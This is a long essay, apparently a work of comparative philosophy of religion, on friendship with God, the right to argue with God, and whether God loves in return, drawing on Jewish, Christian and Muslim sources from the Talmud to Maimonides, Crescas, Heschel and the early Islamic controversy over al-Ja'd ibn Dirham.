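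Rabbi Elazar makes Moses's position sound more like a job. When God tells Moses to "go down" from the mountain, Elazar takes him to mean that Moses must come down from his greatness, which he had only for Israel's sake. Moses is too weak to speak until he realises that the decision depends on him. A man who had only an official's privileges might have accepted God's offer to make him the father of a great nation, but Moses refuses. He argues that if a stool with three legs, meaning the merit of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob, has not withstood God's anger, a stool with one leg cannot. In Exodus he asks God either to forgive the people or to blot him out of God's book. He objects on behalf of people whom God had also promised to love.

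### The man in the circle

Honi the circle-drawer, a wonder-worker of the first century BC, had no such office. According to Sefaria's text of the tractate Taanit (23a), people asked him to pray during a drought, and when no rain came he drew a circle in the dust and stood in it. He told God that the people had turned to him because he was like a member of God's household, and swore not to move until God had mercy on them. A few drops fell, which his students thought were only enough to release him from his oath. Honi said he had asked for rain to fill the cisterns. It then rained so hard that the students thought the world was ending. He said he had not asked for that either, and the rain became gentle, but it went on until people had to climb the Temple Mount to escape the water. He then prayed for it to stop, and the sun came out.

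Shimon ben Shetah, a leading rabbi, sent Honi word that he would have ostracised anyone else. Honi had sworn an oath by God's name that he had no power to keep. In a time like Elijah's, when the prophet had sworn that there would be no rain, one of the two oaths would have been false and disgraced God's name. But Shimon felt he could do nothing, because Honi nagged God like a son who tells his father to bathe him in hot water, rinse him in cold, and give him nuts, almonds, peaches and pomegranates, and whose father does it all. My Jewish Learning's *Taanit 23* notes that the rabbis were appalled but spared Honi because of his extraordinary relationship with God.

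Honi's relationship with God is certainly close, but it is a child's relationship with a father, which Aristotle counted as friendship by superiority. God gives Honi what he asks for without discussion. In an early work quoted by Schwartz, Aquinas considers the objection that sons do not earn anything from their fathers as servants do, because they inherit what belongs to their fathers. Honi has this kind of claim. He relies on being at home in God's house, without arguing from a promise or offering anything in return.

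The Talmud then tells how Honi fell asleep for seventy years. When he woke he went to the study hall, where the scholars were praising the clarity of teaching in Honi's day, but nobody believed that he was Honi or gave him proper respect. He prayed for mercy and died. Rava, a later rabbi, connected this with a popular saying, "Either friendship or death." Although Honi could make God change the weather three times in a day, he needed human companions to live, and Rava does not suggest that God's company might have made up for them.

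### Outvoting heaven

In another Talmudic story (Bava Metzia 59b), a majority of rabbis prevails over God. The rabbis are arguing about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure, and only Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot. In Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, he calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moves a hundred cubits. He makes a stream flow backwards and the walls of the study hall lean inwards. Finally a voice from heaven asks why they are arguing with Eliezer, when he is always right about the law. Rabbi Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that they need not listen to a voice, because God has already given the Torah at Sinai and has written in it that they should follow the majority. Long afterwards, a rabbi asks the prophet Elijah what God did at that moment. Elijah says that God smiled and said, "My children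 have triumphed over Me."

Yeshivat Har Etzion (2024), a religious college in Israel, concludes that the majority's view counts even when it contradicts the truth as heaven sees it. This claim is much bolder than Abraham's at Sodom. Abraham asked God to act on a standard that God already accepted, whereas the rabbis overrule God about the meaning of his own law. They quote God's words to justify this, but not very faithfully, since the verse about the majority warns against following a crowd to do wrong.

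The rabbis then burn everything Eliezer has declared pure and ostracise him. He weeps, and a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are ruined. Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court, later dies when Eliezer bows his head in prayer, and Eliezer's wife explains that the gates of heaven are never locked against people who have suffered cruel words. In My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein says that God accepts majority rule, but not as an excuse for causing pain. The rabbis are therefore free to settle the law of ovens against God's own opinion, but God enforces a limit on that freedom by hearing the man they have hurt.

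It is not obvious that any of this is friendship. A citizen may sue the state and win, and a decent government will comply, but that doesn't make them friends. The story comes closer to friendship because God, unlike a government, is pleased to have lost. But he calls the winners his children, and his pleasure is like a parent's when a child first beats him at chess.

### How far may a partner go?

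Soloveitchik and his former student David Hartman, a rabbi and philosopher who settled in Jerusalem, both thought of human beings as God's partners, but they disagreed about what happens when a partner cannot accept a command. Soloveitchik gave human creativity a large place in Jewish law, and *Halakhic Man* describes a scholar who works out the law with great independence of mind. But his essay *Majesty and Humility* holds that a person who strives for victory must be ready to accept defeat from God, often over what he wants most. Soloveitchik's model is Abraham on the way to Moriah.

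In a lecture to rabbis in 1975, Soloveitchik described a man who had returned to Jewish practice and was engaged to a woman who had converted to Judaism. The man then learned from his grandfather's gravestone that he was descended from the ancient priests, and Jewish law forbids such men to marry converts. Soloveitchik felt for the couple but held that they had to part, because Jews must surrender to God's will.

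Hartman criticised this ruling in *The God Who Hates Lies* (2011). In *A Living Covenant* (1985), he had already argued that God limits himself at Sinai to make room for responsible human partners. He thinks that Soloveitchik lets people think independently about the law but then requires them to give up their moral judgement when it conflicts with a command. Hartman accepts that Moriah is part of the tradition but refuses to make it the centre of the covenant. His model is Abraham at Sodom, who trusted his own sense of justice enough to argue with God.

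Soloveitchik can accept the story of the oven because the rabbis in it were interpreting God's law under a procedure they believed God had given them. Hartman's position requires that people have some say about commands whose meaning is clear. Sodom is quite good evidence for this, and the oven is poor evidence. Neither Sodom nor the calf is a perfect precedent, because Abraham and Moses objected to what God was going to do, not to what he had told them to do. The Bible also has people objecting to God's commands, as when Moses repeatedly tries to get out of going to Pharaoh, but God becomes angry with him and he goes.

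Each of them can appeal to friendship. If God's friend must always give way on serious matters, his right to argue means little. But a man who accepts his friend's wishes only when he already agrees with them gives those wishes little weight. In ordinary friendships, both people sometimes give way. In the stories so far, God gives way quite often, though not usually over something he has commanded.

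### Barkh and the boldness of intimates

Muslim writers also had a story about a man who is rude to God and gets rain, though they had no Sinai covenant between God and one nation to appeal to. Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, a theologian and mystic who died in 1111, tells it in the book on love in his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*. Fons Vitae's *Al-Ghazali on Love, Longing, Intimacy & Contentment* describes the book on love as the first treatise to argue that love between God and man is both possible and necessary.

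After seven years of drought, Moses prays for rain with a great crowd of Israelites. God says he will not answer people so full of sin and tells Moses to ask his servant Barkh. Moses finds Barkh, a black slave with dust on his forehead from prostration in prayer. Barkh goes out and asks God what has come over him. Have his springs run low? Have the winds stopped obeying him? Was he not forgiving before he made any sinners? The rain comes at once. Barkh asks Moses what he thought of how he argued with his Lord, and Moses is angry enough to hit him. God tells Moses that Barkh makes him laugh three times a day.

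The story later appears in the work of the Persian poet Attar. 1Cademy's *The Allegory of Moses and Barkh the Black's Prayer for Rain* summarises his version as showing that intimacy with God can rise above formal religious manners. Al-Ghazali, more cautiously, thinks long intimacy with God can produce a boldness that God tolerates from those who have really reached that state, but that anyone who merely copies it is lost. He says God put up with daring words from Moses but shut Jonah up in the fish for less, because Jonah's state was awe, not intimacy. He also tells of a Sufi, Abu Hafs, who met a poor man who had lost his only donkey. Abu Hafs swore almost the same oath as Honi, that he would not take another step until God gave the donkey back, and it appeared.

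For al-Ghazali, permission to object follows from friendship, whereas under a covenant any party may complain and some may then become friends. His order fits ordinary life better, because people put up with teasing from a friend that they would resent from a stranger. But it also makes the permission less secure, because Barkh has no promise to rely on, only God's continued favor. Nor does his success show that any other slave may do the same.

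### Wanting what God wants

The characters in these stories generally know what God means to do. Most people who pray do not, so Aquinas has to explain how they can share the will of a friend who does not tell them his plans. He says a person can agree with God's will *materially*, by wanting the particular thing God wants, or *formally*, by wanting something for the sake of the ultimate good that God wants. Since nobody knows what God wants in every case, people have to agree with him formally but not materially.

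*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* applies this to an imaginary woman, Catherine, who is choosing between marriage and religious life. Both are good, and no commandment tells her which to choose. If she chooses with God as her final end, she wills as God wants her to. The article takes a second example from Schwartz, who distinguishes the end of an action, the means to it and how the means lead to the end. In a drought, a believer may know that God wills the drought for some good purpose without knowing how it serves that purpose. She can accept the drought because she trusts God.

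Aquinas need not condemn Honi and Barkh for wanting their droughts to end. In the *Summa* he gives the example of a thief sentenced to death. The judge is right to want the execution because it is just, and the thief's wife is also right to want him to live, because his death is bad for him and his family. God looks after the good of the whole universe, while a human being looks after a narrower good. So a person may want something other than what God wants and, in wanting it, do what God wants him to do. On this account, Abraham was right to plead for Sodom even though God was right to destroy it.

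This leaves more room for objection than one might expect from Aquinas, who defines friendship partly by agreement. But he treats the disagreement as a result of human ignorance. In heaven, he says, people will see how each thing they want is related to what God wants, and will agree with God about particulars as well. In the rabbis' story of the oven, by contrast, God knows that the majority is wrong and enjoys its victory all the same, so the disagreement is part of the relationship and more knowledge would not end it.

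Aquinas differs from the covenant account on what gives a weak party a claim on a very strong one. He teaches that nobody deserves anything from God without charity. In Schwartz's non-theological restatement, when two people are very unequal, the inferior's actions give him no just claim on the superior unless the two are friends. Nothing the inferior does could be in proportion to what the superior does, so he cannot earn a return. But friends act together, and their shared action has the superior's worth as well as the inferior's. For Schwartz, an action is shared in this way when neither person is merely a part or tool of the other, both cooperate freely, and both share the reasons for it. He stresses that the two become friends and become able to owe each other things at the same time, as they become partners, so friendship does not come before justice.

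If that is right, Abraham did not need a treaty to have a claim on God, because being God's friend would have been enough. Schwartz notices, but does not pursue, the problem that if God rewards an action because it is partly his own, he may only be rewarding himself. The human partner would then be like a child who "helps" his father build a wall and gets a share of the wages, more from kindness than from justice. Aquinas partly answers this by insisting that charity is a person's own love, since the human partner then really does contribute to the action.

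### Kant's test, and McFague's

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant defines perfect friendship as the union of two people through equal love and equal respect. Love draws them together, and respect keeps them at a proper distance, so that neither presumes on the other. Kant thinks even a favour can upset this balance. The friend who accepts it can still expect equal love but not equal respect, because he is under an obligation and cannot impose one in return. For this reason, he says, a protector and the person he protects may love each other but aren't friends.

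On this definition nobody is God's friend, since everyone owes God everything. A covenant partly answers this objection because it lets people impose an obligation in return, as Moses does when he holds God to his oath. But God took on that obligation out of generosity, so it is also a favour. Kant's own example of the duty to object is Abraham at Moriah. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he says Abraham should have told the voice that he was quite certain he ought not to kill his good son, and not at all certain that the voice was God's. This Abraham would be refusing to believe that God could give such an order, so he would not be objecting to God, as a friend might.

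Sallie McFague, an American Protestant theologian, thinks the trouble lies in imagining God as a ruler. In *Models of God* (1987), written with nuclear weapons and the destruction of nature in mind, she argues that picturing God as a king encourages people either to dominate the world or to leave its fate to him. She proposes thinking of God as mother, lover and friend. Friends choose each other freely and work together for something they both care about, so people who see God as a friend will see caring for the world as their responsibility too. If she is right, the question whether God's friend may object hardly arises, because friends would not give each other orders.

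But McFague offers these images as metaphors, which fit God in some ways and not in others, and she recommends them largely for what they would lead people to do. This is a good reason to use a metaphor, but it does not show that God and human beings are friends. Abraham's argument also depended on the image she wants to replace. He asked whether the judge of all the earth would do justice, and he could not have made that appeal to God if God had been only his companion in caring for Sodom.

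Schwartz's three conditions are a more useful test than Kant's, because two people can act together without being equals. God and Abraham come close to meeting them at Sodom, where God shares his reasons and Abraham answers with his own, and so do God and Moses over the golden calf. Honi gets what he wants, but he and God do not share reasons. At Moriah God keeps his reasons to himself, and if Abraham is still his friend there, it is because of their earlier dealings. Being allowed to object is not enough for friendship, since favourites, spoiled sons and citizens with lawyers may object too. An argument looks like friendship only when both sides care about the matter and answer each other's reasons, and even then God can end it when he likes. In Deuteronomy 3, Moses asks for something for himself, to cross the Jordan and see the good land, and God angrily tells him never to speak of it again.

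## Does God love back, and does he gain anything by it?

The God who argues with Abraham and Moses seems to care what they think of him. He grows angry and gives way, and in one rabbinic story he smiles when he loses an argument. Maimonides could not take this picture literally, because he ruled that God has no body and denied that God has feelings. He therefore had to explain how such a God could have a friend.

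### The lovesick man

Maimonides explains Abraham's title in his code of Jewish law (Sefaria, *Mishneh Torah, Repentance.10*). He says that people who keep the commandments to win blessings or escape curses serve God out of fear, which he thinks will do for children, women and the uneducated until they know more. Someone who serves out of love does what is true "because it is true", and good comes to him in the end although he was not aiming at it. Not every wise man reaches this level, but Abraham did, and so God called him *ohev*. Maimonides takes this word from Isaiah literally, to mean that Abraham loved God.

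Maimonides compares love for God to lovesickness. A lovesick man thinks about one woman when he sits down, gets up, eats and drinks, and a person's love for God should be even stronger. Maimonides has in mind the constancy of the lovesick man's attention, although infatuated people often know very little about the person they adore, and he holds that people can love God only in proportion to their knowledge of him. In his philosophical work, the *Guide of the Perplexed* (III.51), the highest worship is to fix one's thought on God after learning all one can about him. He says Moses and the patriarchs could do this even while talking to people or looking after their flocks.

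In the next chapter he writes that the intellect joins such a person to God. In the English version of *Part 3, Chapter 52*, the king who "cleaves to us and embraces us is the Intellect that influences us". Medieval Aristotelians thought that human understanding flows from God by way of a higher intellect. God's embrace is therefore the knowledge that reaches a person who thinks about him. Later Jews usually called closeness to God *devekut*, or cleaving, and many expected more warmth from it.

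### A God without feelings

For Maimonides, God does not become lovesick, because his moods cannot change. Lebens (2021), in *Is God a person?*, sets out the reasoning. Whatever changes goes from being potentially something to actually being it, and something else has to cause the change. God is the ultimate cause of all change, so if his mood changed, there would have to be a cause behind him, and he would not be the ultimate cause. When the Bible describes God as angry or loving, it therefore describes his effects, which can differ while his action stays the same, as fire softens some things and hardens others. In the *Guide* (I.54), Maimonides says people call God merciful because he gives embryos what they need to grow and survive, as a human being might do out of pity.

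Maimonides thinks that calling God loving or angry describes only how he acts. To say that God loves Abraham can mean only that God treats him as a loving friend would. Aquinas explains God's anger in the same way, but he thinks that God really loves.

The Catholic philosopher Herbert McCabe, whom Lebens quotes, argued that God's lack of sympathy no more makes him callous than his inability to support Glasgow Celtic makes him a Rangers fan. McCabe thinks that sympathy is a bridge between two separate people, and that God, who holds each creature in being from within, is too close to need one. Lebens sees why a believer might find this comforting, but answers that God still feels nothing, however close he may be. He compares God to a rock on a beach, which is not callous but does seem to be indifferent.

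Kreisel (2015), in *Judaism as Philosophy*, asks how anyone could yearn for a God who does not know him. Judah Halevi, a Jewish poet and thinker of the generation before Maimonides, had contrasted the God of Aristotle, whom people discover by reasoning, with the God of Abraham, for whom they are ready to die. Maimonides requires Jews to die rather than deny God, so his God seems to be the God of Abraham. But he also says that Abraham reached God by reasoning. Kreisel therefore considers whether Maimonides thought Aristotle's God deserved a lover's passion. In his *Book of the Commandments*, Maimonides says that a man who loves someone praises him and calls on others to befriend him, as Abraham did for God.

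Readers have argued since Maimonides's time over whether he secretly accepted Aristotle's God. In public he taught that God knows what people do and rewards or punishes them for it. If he meant this, God knew Abraham, though that is still less than returning his affection.

### Could God be the teacher?

In his commentary on *Avot*, a collection of rabbinic sayings, Maimonides uses Aristotle's three kinds of friendship to explain the advice "acquire for yourself a friend". Seeman (2015), in *Maimonides and Friendship*, points out that Maimonides' model of friendship based on virtue is the love between a teacher and a student. Aristotle's model was two good people who are equals. Because a teacher knows more than his student, Maimonides allows the best kind of friendship to include an inequality, which Aristotle reserved for friendship by superiority.

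The friends in this commentary are human beings, and Maimonides does not extend the comparison to God. He could easily have described God as the teacher, because he thought that God is the source of all human understanding and that the commandments educate the people who keep them.

His definition of such friends may explain why. Both want the same good, and each wants the other's help in reaching it. A human teacher gets help from his students. In his law code, Maimonides repeats a rabbi's remark that he had learned much from his teachers, more from his colleagues and most of all from his students, and adds that a small stick can set a large one alight. No student could help God in this way, because God has nothing to learn. The model still works when the teacher knows far more than the student, but not when the teacher gains nothing from the student.

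In a story from the same commentary, which Seeman retells, the sage Antigonos taught his students to be like servants who serve without seeking a reward. Two students, Zadok and Boethus, took him to mean that there was no reward, and left to found sects of their own. Maimonides wanted teachers to reveal the ideal of disinterested love gradually.

### Why the giver loves more

Hasdai Crescas, a rabbi in Aragon, thought that philosophers like Maimonides had let Aristotle spoil Judaism. He led the Jews of Spain after the massacres of 1391. He lost his son in the massacres and compared him to Isaac. Roslyn Weiss, who translated Crescas's *Light of the Lord (Or Hashem)* (2018), says that Abraham, not Moses, is its most prominent biblical figure because Abraham loved God with complete devotion. For Crescas, love rather than intellect joins people to God. He thought that philosophers understand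 a good deal about God but generally do not love him, and that anybody can come to love him by keeping the commandments.

Crescas works out what God's love is by asking how God can feel joy. The Book of Psalms says, "Let the Lord rejoice in his works", and a Jewish wedding blessing mentions the joy in God's dwelling. But joy seems to be a passion, something that happens to a person, and Crescas agrees with Maimonides that nothing happens to God. *Hasdai Crescas & Leone Ebreo on Love and Joy* (Harvey, 2024) translates passages in which Crescas answers that God's joy is something God does. God willingly brings everything into existence and keeps it in existence by continually giving it goodness. Someone who gives willingly takes pleasure in giving, and Crescas defines love as this "pleasure of the will".

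Crescas argues that a perfect being loves what is good, and that the more perfect it is, the more it loves and the more pleasure it takes in doing good. God is infinitely more perfect than Abraham, so God loves Abraham more than Abraham loves God. Crescas finds support in the Hebrew. Isaiah uses an ordinary word, *ahavah*, for Abraham's love, but Deuteronomy 10:15 uses *hesheq*, a word for passion, for God's love for the patriarchs.

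Aristotle had said that the better friend should be loved more than he loves, meaning that the lesser friend owes him more love. Crescas could agree that Abraham owes God more love than he can ever give, but he denies that the better friend therefore loves less. Plato had gone further and argued in the *Symposium* that lovers desire what they lack, which would mean that a god who lacks nothing cannot love. Crescas avoids this conclusion by modelling God's love on that of someone who gives rather than someone who wants.

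Aristotle offers some support for Crescas's claim that God loves Abraham more than Abraham loves God. In Book IX, chapter 7, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them, just as craftsmen and poets love their work more than it would love them if it came to life. Crescas's God is a benefactor of this kind. But the comparison also suggests that Abraham is God's work, and a poet's love for his poems is not friendship.

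Crescas's account also answers the worry that a God with no needs would have no reason to love, since he claims that a perfect being loves to do good. Posen Library's *Mikveh Yisra’el (The Hope of Israel)* argues that a perfect lover who needs nobody cannot have an ulterior motive, so he must love faithfully whomever he loves, and it applies this to God's love for the descendants of Abraham. Aristotle had used God's self-sufficiency to show that God has no friends, but this argument uses it to show that God's love is sincere. The argument assumes that God loves someone to begin with, and Crescas's claim explains why he would.

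### Does Abraham make any difference?

Crescas's God and Abraham love each other, but it is harder to say whether either loves in response to the other. Lebens thinks that relationships between persons depend on sharing emotions, as when a couple watch a film together and each enjoys it partly because the other does. Crescas's God knows exactly what Abraham feels, but in the way that Tolstoy knows what Anna Karenina feels. God's knowledge creates the feeling, so Abraham's feelings never affect God's.

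Crescas also believed that causes determine human choices. Weiss writes in her introduction to Crescas that God gives the commandments because they cause people to become attached to him. She finds human freedom in the effort and willingness a person brings to what he is caused to do. Jacob knows God has promised to protect him from his brother Esau, yet he prays, prepares for war and sends gifts, because he does not know which of these God will use. Abraham is a willing lover in the same sense. Aristotle asked only that friends return each other's goodwill and know that they do, and God and Abraham meet that condition, though God has arranged both sides of the exchange.

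When Crescas discusses God's joy, he mentions the verse in Genesis that says God was sad at heart before the flood. Harvey infers that bad human conduct makes Crescas's God sad. By contrast, Lebens thinks Crescas allows God no suffering, because suffering would mean that God was in need. Lebens's reading suits the argument better, because Crescas can explain joy as the pleasure of giving, but there is no similar way to explain sadness as something God does.

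Judah Abravanel, a Jewish philosopher in Italy known as Leone Ebreo, took over much of this account in his *Dialogues of Love*. But he also wrote that a beautiful effect makes its cause more beautiful and gives it reason to rejoice, which comes close to saying that God gains something from his creatures. One of his two speakers, Sophia, hints that neither lover has to love more than the other. He promised a fourth dialogue, but either he never wrote it or it has been lost.

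### Loving without being loved

Baruch Spinoza, whom the Jewish community of Amsterdam expelled in 1656, read both Crescas and Leone, and thought the idea of a God who loves Abraham was contradictory. In the *Ethics* he defines joy as passing to a greater perfection, and love as joy together with the idea of an outside cause. Since God cannot become more perfect, he has no passions and, strictly speaking, loves and hates nobody (Part V, proposition 17).

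Two propositions later, Spinoza says that whoever loves God cannot try to make God love him in return. If I tried, I would be wanting God to feel joy because of me, and so to become more perfect. God cannot become more perfect and still be God, so I would be wanting the God I love not to exist. But losing what we love saddens us, and nobody tries to be sad. Goethe admired this proposition for its unselfishness, although in Spinoza's proof the lover gives up hope of being loved back because that hope makes no sense. The proof resembles Aristotle's puzzle about wishing a friend to become a god, except that here God is the one who would no longer be himself.

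In proposition 36, however, Spinoza partly reverses his denial that God loves human beings. He believes that only one substance exists, which he calls God or nature, and that human minds are among the ways it exists. When a mind understands things through their eternal causes, it feels joy and recognises God as the cause. Because the mind is part of how God exists, Spinoza says its love for God is part of the infinite love with which God loves himself. God therefore loves human beings in loving himself. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali had also held that God loves only himself.

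Aquinas objected to Lombard that if the love is God's, the human lover does nothing. This objection does not apply to Spinoza, since for him my mind really does the loving. But Spinoza's God is not a person who could love me for my own sake, as Aristotle expected a friend to do. Nor could Spinoza's wise man argue with God as Abraham did about Sodom, though he may be happier than Abraham was.

### A need on high

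Maimonides, Crescas and Spinoza agree that God does not need human beings. Job 35:7 expresses the same idea as a question: if you are righteous, what do you give God? Many kabbalists, the Jewish mystics whose movement grew up in medieval Provence and Spain, answered that a person does give God something, and they described worship as a "need on high".

Nahmanides, who defended Judaism before the king of Aragon, was one of the first to write that God gains something from his relationship with people. In Exodus 29:46, God says that he brought the Israelites out of Egypt so that he might dwell among them. Nahmanides calls it a great secret that this dwelling meets a need of God's and not only a human one. But in his comment on the law about birds' nests in Deuteronomy 22, he quotes a verse from Job and insists that the commandments benefit only the people who keep them.

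Kabbalists could hold both views because they distinguished the infinite God, who needs nothing, from the ten powers, or *sefirot*, through which he acts in the world. They thought that sin disturbs the harmony among these powers and that keeping the commandments restores it. The last of the ten is the Shekhinah, God's presence, which goes into exile with Israel. *And you shall love Hashem your Elohim* summarizes a passage in the Zohar, the main book of the Kabbalah, in which Rabbi Yosi describes God's pleasure in Israel when it lives in its own land and his anguish when it is in exile. Rabbi Aba adds that Abraham put the love of God before his own will, his family and his wealth, and that every world was blessed because of him.

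For a kabbalist, someone who prays or feeds the poor makes a difference to God's own life, so God's friends matter to him as human friends matter to each other. This answers a part of the disparity problem that Aquinas could answer only indirectly, through joy in God's goodness and help for other people.

The idea that God needs worship also brings back the suspicion that he has an ulterior motive. Aristotle thought that people who love each other for their usefulness do not really love each other, and stop being friends when the benefits stop. God might likewise value Abraham as a shopkeeper values a regular customer. A kabbalist could reply that friends need each other even when they are not using each other, because a person can need a friend's company and not just something that anybody could provide. This reply works better if God needs Abraham's love than if he needs a certain number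 of correctly performed commandments. The saying about worship is compatible with both.

### Heschel's God in search of partners

Abraham Joshua Heschel, a Polish-born rabbi who taught in New York, came from a family of leaders in Hasidism, the movement that had popularized the Kabbalah. He thought philosophers had replaced the God of the Bible with a God too exalted to care. In *God in Search of Man* (1955), he argued that the Bible is mainly about God's search for human beings, not their search for him. Heschel thought God needs people because God freely chose to make them his partners.

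Heschel found his evidence in the prophets. In a passage that Lebens quotes, he describes the prophet's basic experience as "a fellowship with the feelings of God". He calls these feelings *pathos*. When the poor suffer injustice, God is angry or hurt, and the prophet feels this with him. Aristotle lists sharing a friend's griefs and joys among the marks of friendship, as Heschel's prophet does with God. A student of Heschel's thought called this God "the most moved mover", a play on Aristotle's unmoved mover.

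Lebens gives his own argument that God has feelings other than joy. He and his wife once visited a man in rural Swaziland who was dying of AIDS. The king had taxed donated medicine and was building palaces for his fifteen wives, while the roads were too poor for sick people in the countryside to reach a hospital. The man's wife had already died, so his children would soon be orphans. As they left, the tour leader said he wanted the visitors to feel angry. Lebens thinks the leader was right, because someone who knew all the facts and felt no anger would not have fully understood what was happening. By the same reasoning, Crescas's God, who knows the man's pain but can feel only joy, would not fully understand it either.

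This argument is strong for us, who often discover through anger that something is wrong, but weaker for a God who already knows exactly how wrong it is. Friendship, though, gives another reason to want God to feel anger or sorrow. Anyone in the dying man's place might reasonably feel that a friend who remained perfectly joyful was not much of a friend, however well he understood.

### Is a God who can be hurt still God?

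Eliezer Berkovits, an Orthodox rabbi and philosopher, was shocked by Heschel's theology, which he thought made God far too human. The Greek poet Xenophanes had long before mocked people for picturing gods as human, saying that if oxen and horses could draw, they would draw gods like oxen and horses. Heschel replied that oxen do not draw gods. He thought people may describe God in terms of emotion because emotion is part of what makes them look for God.

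The harder objection is that if human beings can hurt God, he is vulnerable, and an all-powerful being should not be. Heschel answered with the kabbalistic idea of *tzimtzum*, or contraction, in which God draws back to make room for a world. On this view, God limits himself by choice, and his emotions are like clothes that he puts on and can take off.

Lebens doubts that suffering which God can end whenever he likes is really suffering. He considers three examples from Anastasia Scrutton, a philosopher who defends the idea that God suffers in this way. A woman may choose to have a baby, but once she is in labour she cannot choose to stop the pain. A saint who goes to live among lepers catches leprosy and cannot cure it. Lebens thinks the saint's poverty, however, would not feel much like poverty if he could telephone rich relatives at any time. A martyr under torture comes closest to Heschel's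 God, because he could end his pain by giving up his faith. Yet he finds giving it up unthinkable, and Lebens is not sure that a perfect being would ever be in that position.

A perfectly good being, however, seems likely to be in that position. A mother with a sick child might refuse a pill that would stop her from caring what happened to him. Only her love stops her from taking it, and her worry is real. If God could stop caring about Israel but finds it unthinkable, his grief is no more a pretence than hers.

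Lebens's other main objection goes back to Maimonides. If God is the ultimate explanation of all change, creatures cannot explain changes in him. One could reply that God creates and sustains the world, and only then responds to what happens in it. Lebens thinks this would still put God and the world on the same level, because each would explain something about the other. But parents explain why their children exist, and children explain why their parents are tired, and the parents still come first. A defender of Heschel can accept that creatures explain some of God's feelings, provided that they do not explain his existence. He must then give up the claim that God explains everything, and Maimonides thought that a being who did not explain everything would not be God.

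### The author in the story

Lebens thinks the arguments for a God who feels and for a God who does not change are equally strong, and he tries to keep both by using an idea from Hasidic thought. God is all-powerful, so every feature of every object depends entirely on his will. Lebens argues that anything that depends so completely on a mind is an idea in that mind. The world is therefore something like a story that God tells himself, in which he appears as a character.

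As the author outside the story, God is timeless and self-sufficient, and nothing affects him. As a character inside it, he creates the world, limits his power, makes covenants, gives people freedom and shares his feelings with prophets. Maimonides and Crescas were describing the author, and Heschel the character. God can be both fully a person and not a person at all without contradiction, because the two statements are true at different levels. The kabbalists had similarly separated need from perfection by placing the need among the *sefirot* and not in the infinite God.

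One could object that such a God does not really love anyone, since from his point of view as author Abraham does not exist. Lebens gives two replies. The first is that people do feel for characters they have invented, and Tolstoy is said to have wept when he realised how Anna Karenina would die. The second is that it is as true that God loves us as that we are flesh and blood, because both are true inside the story. Lebens says this should be enough for us.

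The second reply is better. If I am real enough to have friends, a friend who is just as real as I am is not a lesser friend. Tolstoy's tears for Anna Karenina are a less helpful example, because he could have let her live.

The difficulty is that the God who loves Abraham in the story is supposed to be the same God who tells it. Christians who say that Christ suffered as a man but not as God face a similar question. Lebens allows that, from outside the story, human beings may not be free and may be only characters. In that case, God the character listened and answered when Abraham pleaded for Sodom, but God the author had written both sides of the argument.

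## Could Muslim theologians accept that God has a friend?

According to Muslim historians, the governor of Iraq killed a man named al-Ja'd ibn Dirham for denying that God took Abraham as *khalil*, the Qur'an's word for an intimate friend. Four centuries later, Maimonides taught something similar, that God has no feelings, and he remained a leading authority among Jews.

In an eleventh-century hadith collection by al-Bayhaqi, reproduced by Hadith Unlocked, the killing takes place at Wasit on the Feast of Sacrifice, when Muslims slaughter animals in memory of Abraham's readiness to give up his son. The governor, Khalid al-Qasri, tells the congregation to go and make their sacrifices. He says he will sacrifice al-Ja'd, who "claims that Allah did not take Ibrahim as a khaleel" (translated in *Khalid bin Abdullah al-Qasree*, Abu Iyaad, 2009) and denies that God spoke to Moses. Khalid then comes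 down and slaughters him.

### What al-Ja'd and Jahm may have said

Al-Bayhaqi's version depends on one eyewitness, whose son and grandson handed the story down. Other versions differ. Ibn Kathir, in a passage from Salafi Dawah Manchester's *4 excerpts from al bidaayah wan nihaayah* (2020), puts the killing at Kufa, where al-Ja'd had fled after teaching in Damascus that God created the Qur'an. The historian Gerald Hawting, in *The case of Ja'd b. Dirham and the punishment of 'heretics'* (2009), finds confusion about the place and date. The early accounts he compares come from the ninth century, more than a hundred years after the event, and one report does not mention the feast. The feast also makes the story suspiciously neat, because al-Ja'd, who denied Abraham's friendship with God, dies like the animal that God accepted in place of Abraham's son.

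Politics may have motivated the killing or shaped how people remembered it. Al-Ja'd is supposed to have taught Marwan II, the last Umayyad caliph, whose enemies insulted him by nicknaming him after al-Ja'd. Andrew Marsham, in *Public Execution in the Umayyad Period* (2011), thinks Hawting is often right that rulers of the time portrayed political opposition as heresy. According to *Did Ja'd bin Dirham offer sacrifice on behalf of Khalid al-Qasri?*, a polemical post on a Muslim website, the twentieth-century scholar al-Kawthari called the story famous but unproven.

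It is also unclear what al-Ja'd denied. In the sermon's account he contradicted the Qur'an, where God takes Abraham as *khalil* (4:125) and speaks to Moses (4:164). But according to Hawting, his accusers said he objected to the view that God has friends or speaks in the way human beings do. Someone could reject that view and still accept both verses. Al-Zamakhshari took a similar position four centuries later, reading Abraham's title as a metaphor, and was not killed for it.

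Al-Bayhaqi's source adds that Jahm ibn Safwan took the doctrine from al-Ja'd. Later Muslims called many different opponents "Jahmites" after Jahm, but very little about him is certain. He was a scribe to a rebel leader in Khurasan, in the east of the empire, and a police chief executed him in 746, after the revolt failed. In Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jahm b. Ṣafwān*, Josef van Ess observes that Jahm's only surviving words concern Turks, Persians and Byzantines. Later writers present him as a systematic theologian who thought that God is wholly unlike everything else, has no attributes, and directs even the human will. The best-known attack on his followers is attributed to the ninth-century scholar Ahmad ibn Hanbal, but *Ibn Ḥanbal's Refutation of the Jahmiyya* (McLaren 2020) finds that it reached its first full form only after the middle of the tenth century.

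The argument against God's friendship that people usually connect with al-Ja'd and Jahm comes to us from an even later opponent, the Syrian theologian Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328. He says the Jahmites denied that God and human beings really love each other. They argued that love requires *munasaba*, an affinity or proportion between lover and beloved, and that there is none between the eternal God and things that came into being. Ibn Taymiyya names al-Ja'd as the first Muslim to teach this. He may be right, since the argument fits what others report about Jahm's view of God, but he could also be attributing to al-Ja'd reasons that later theologians worked out.

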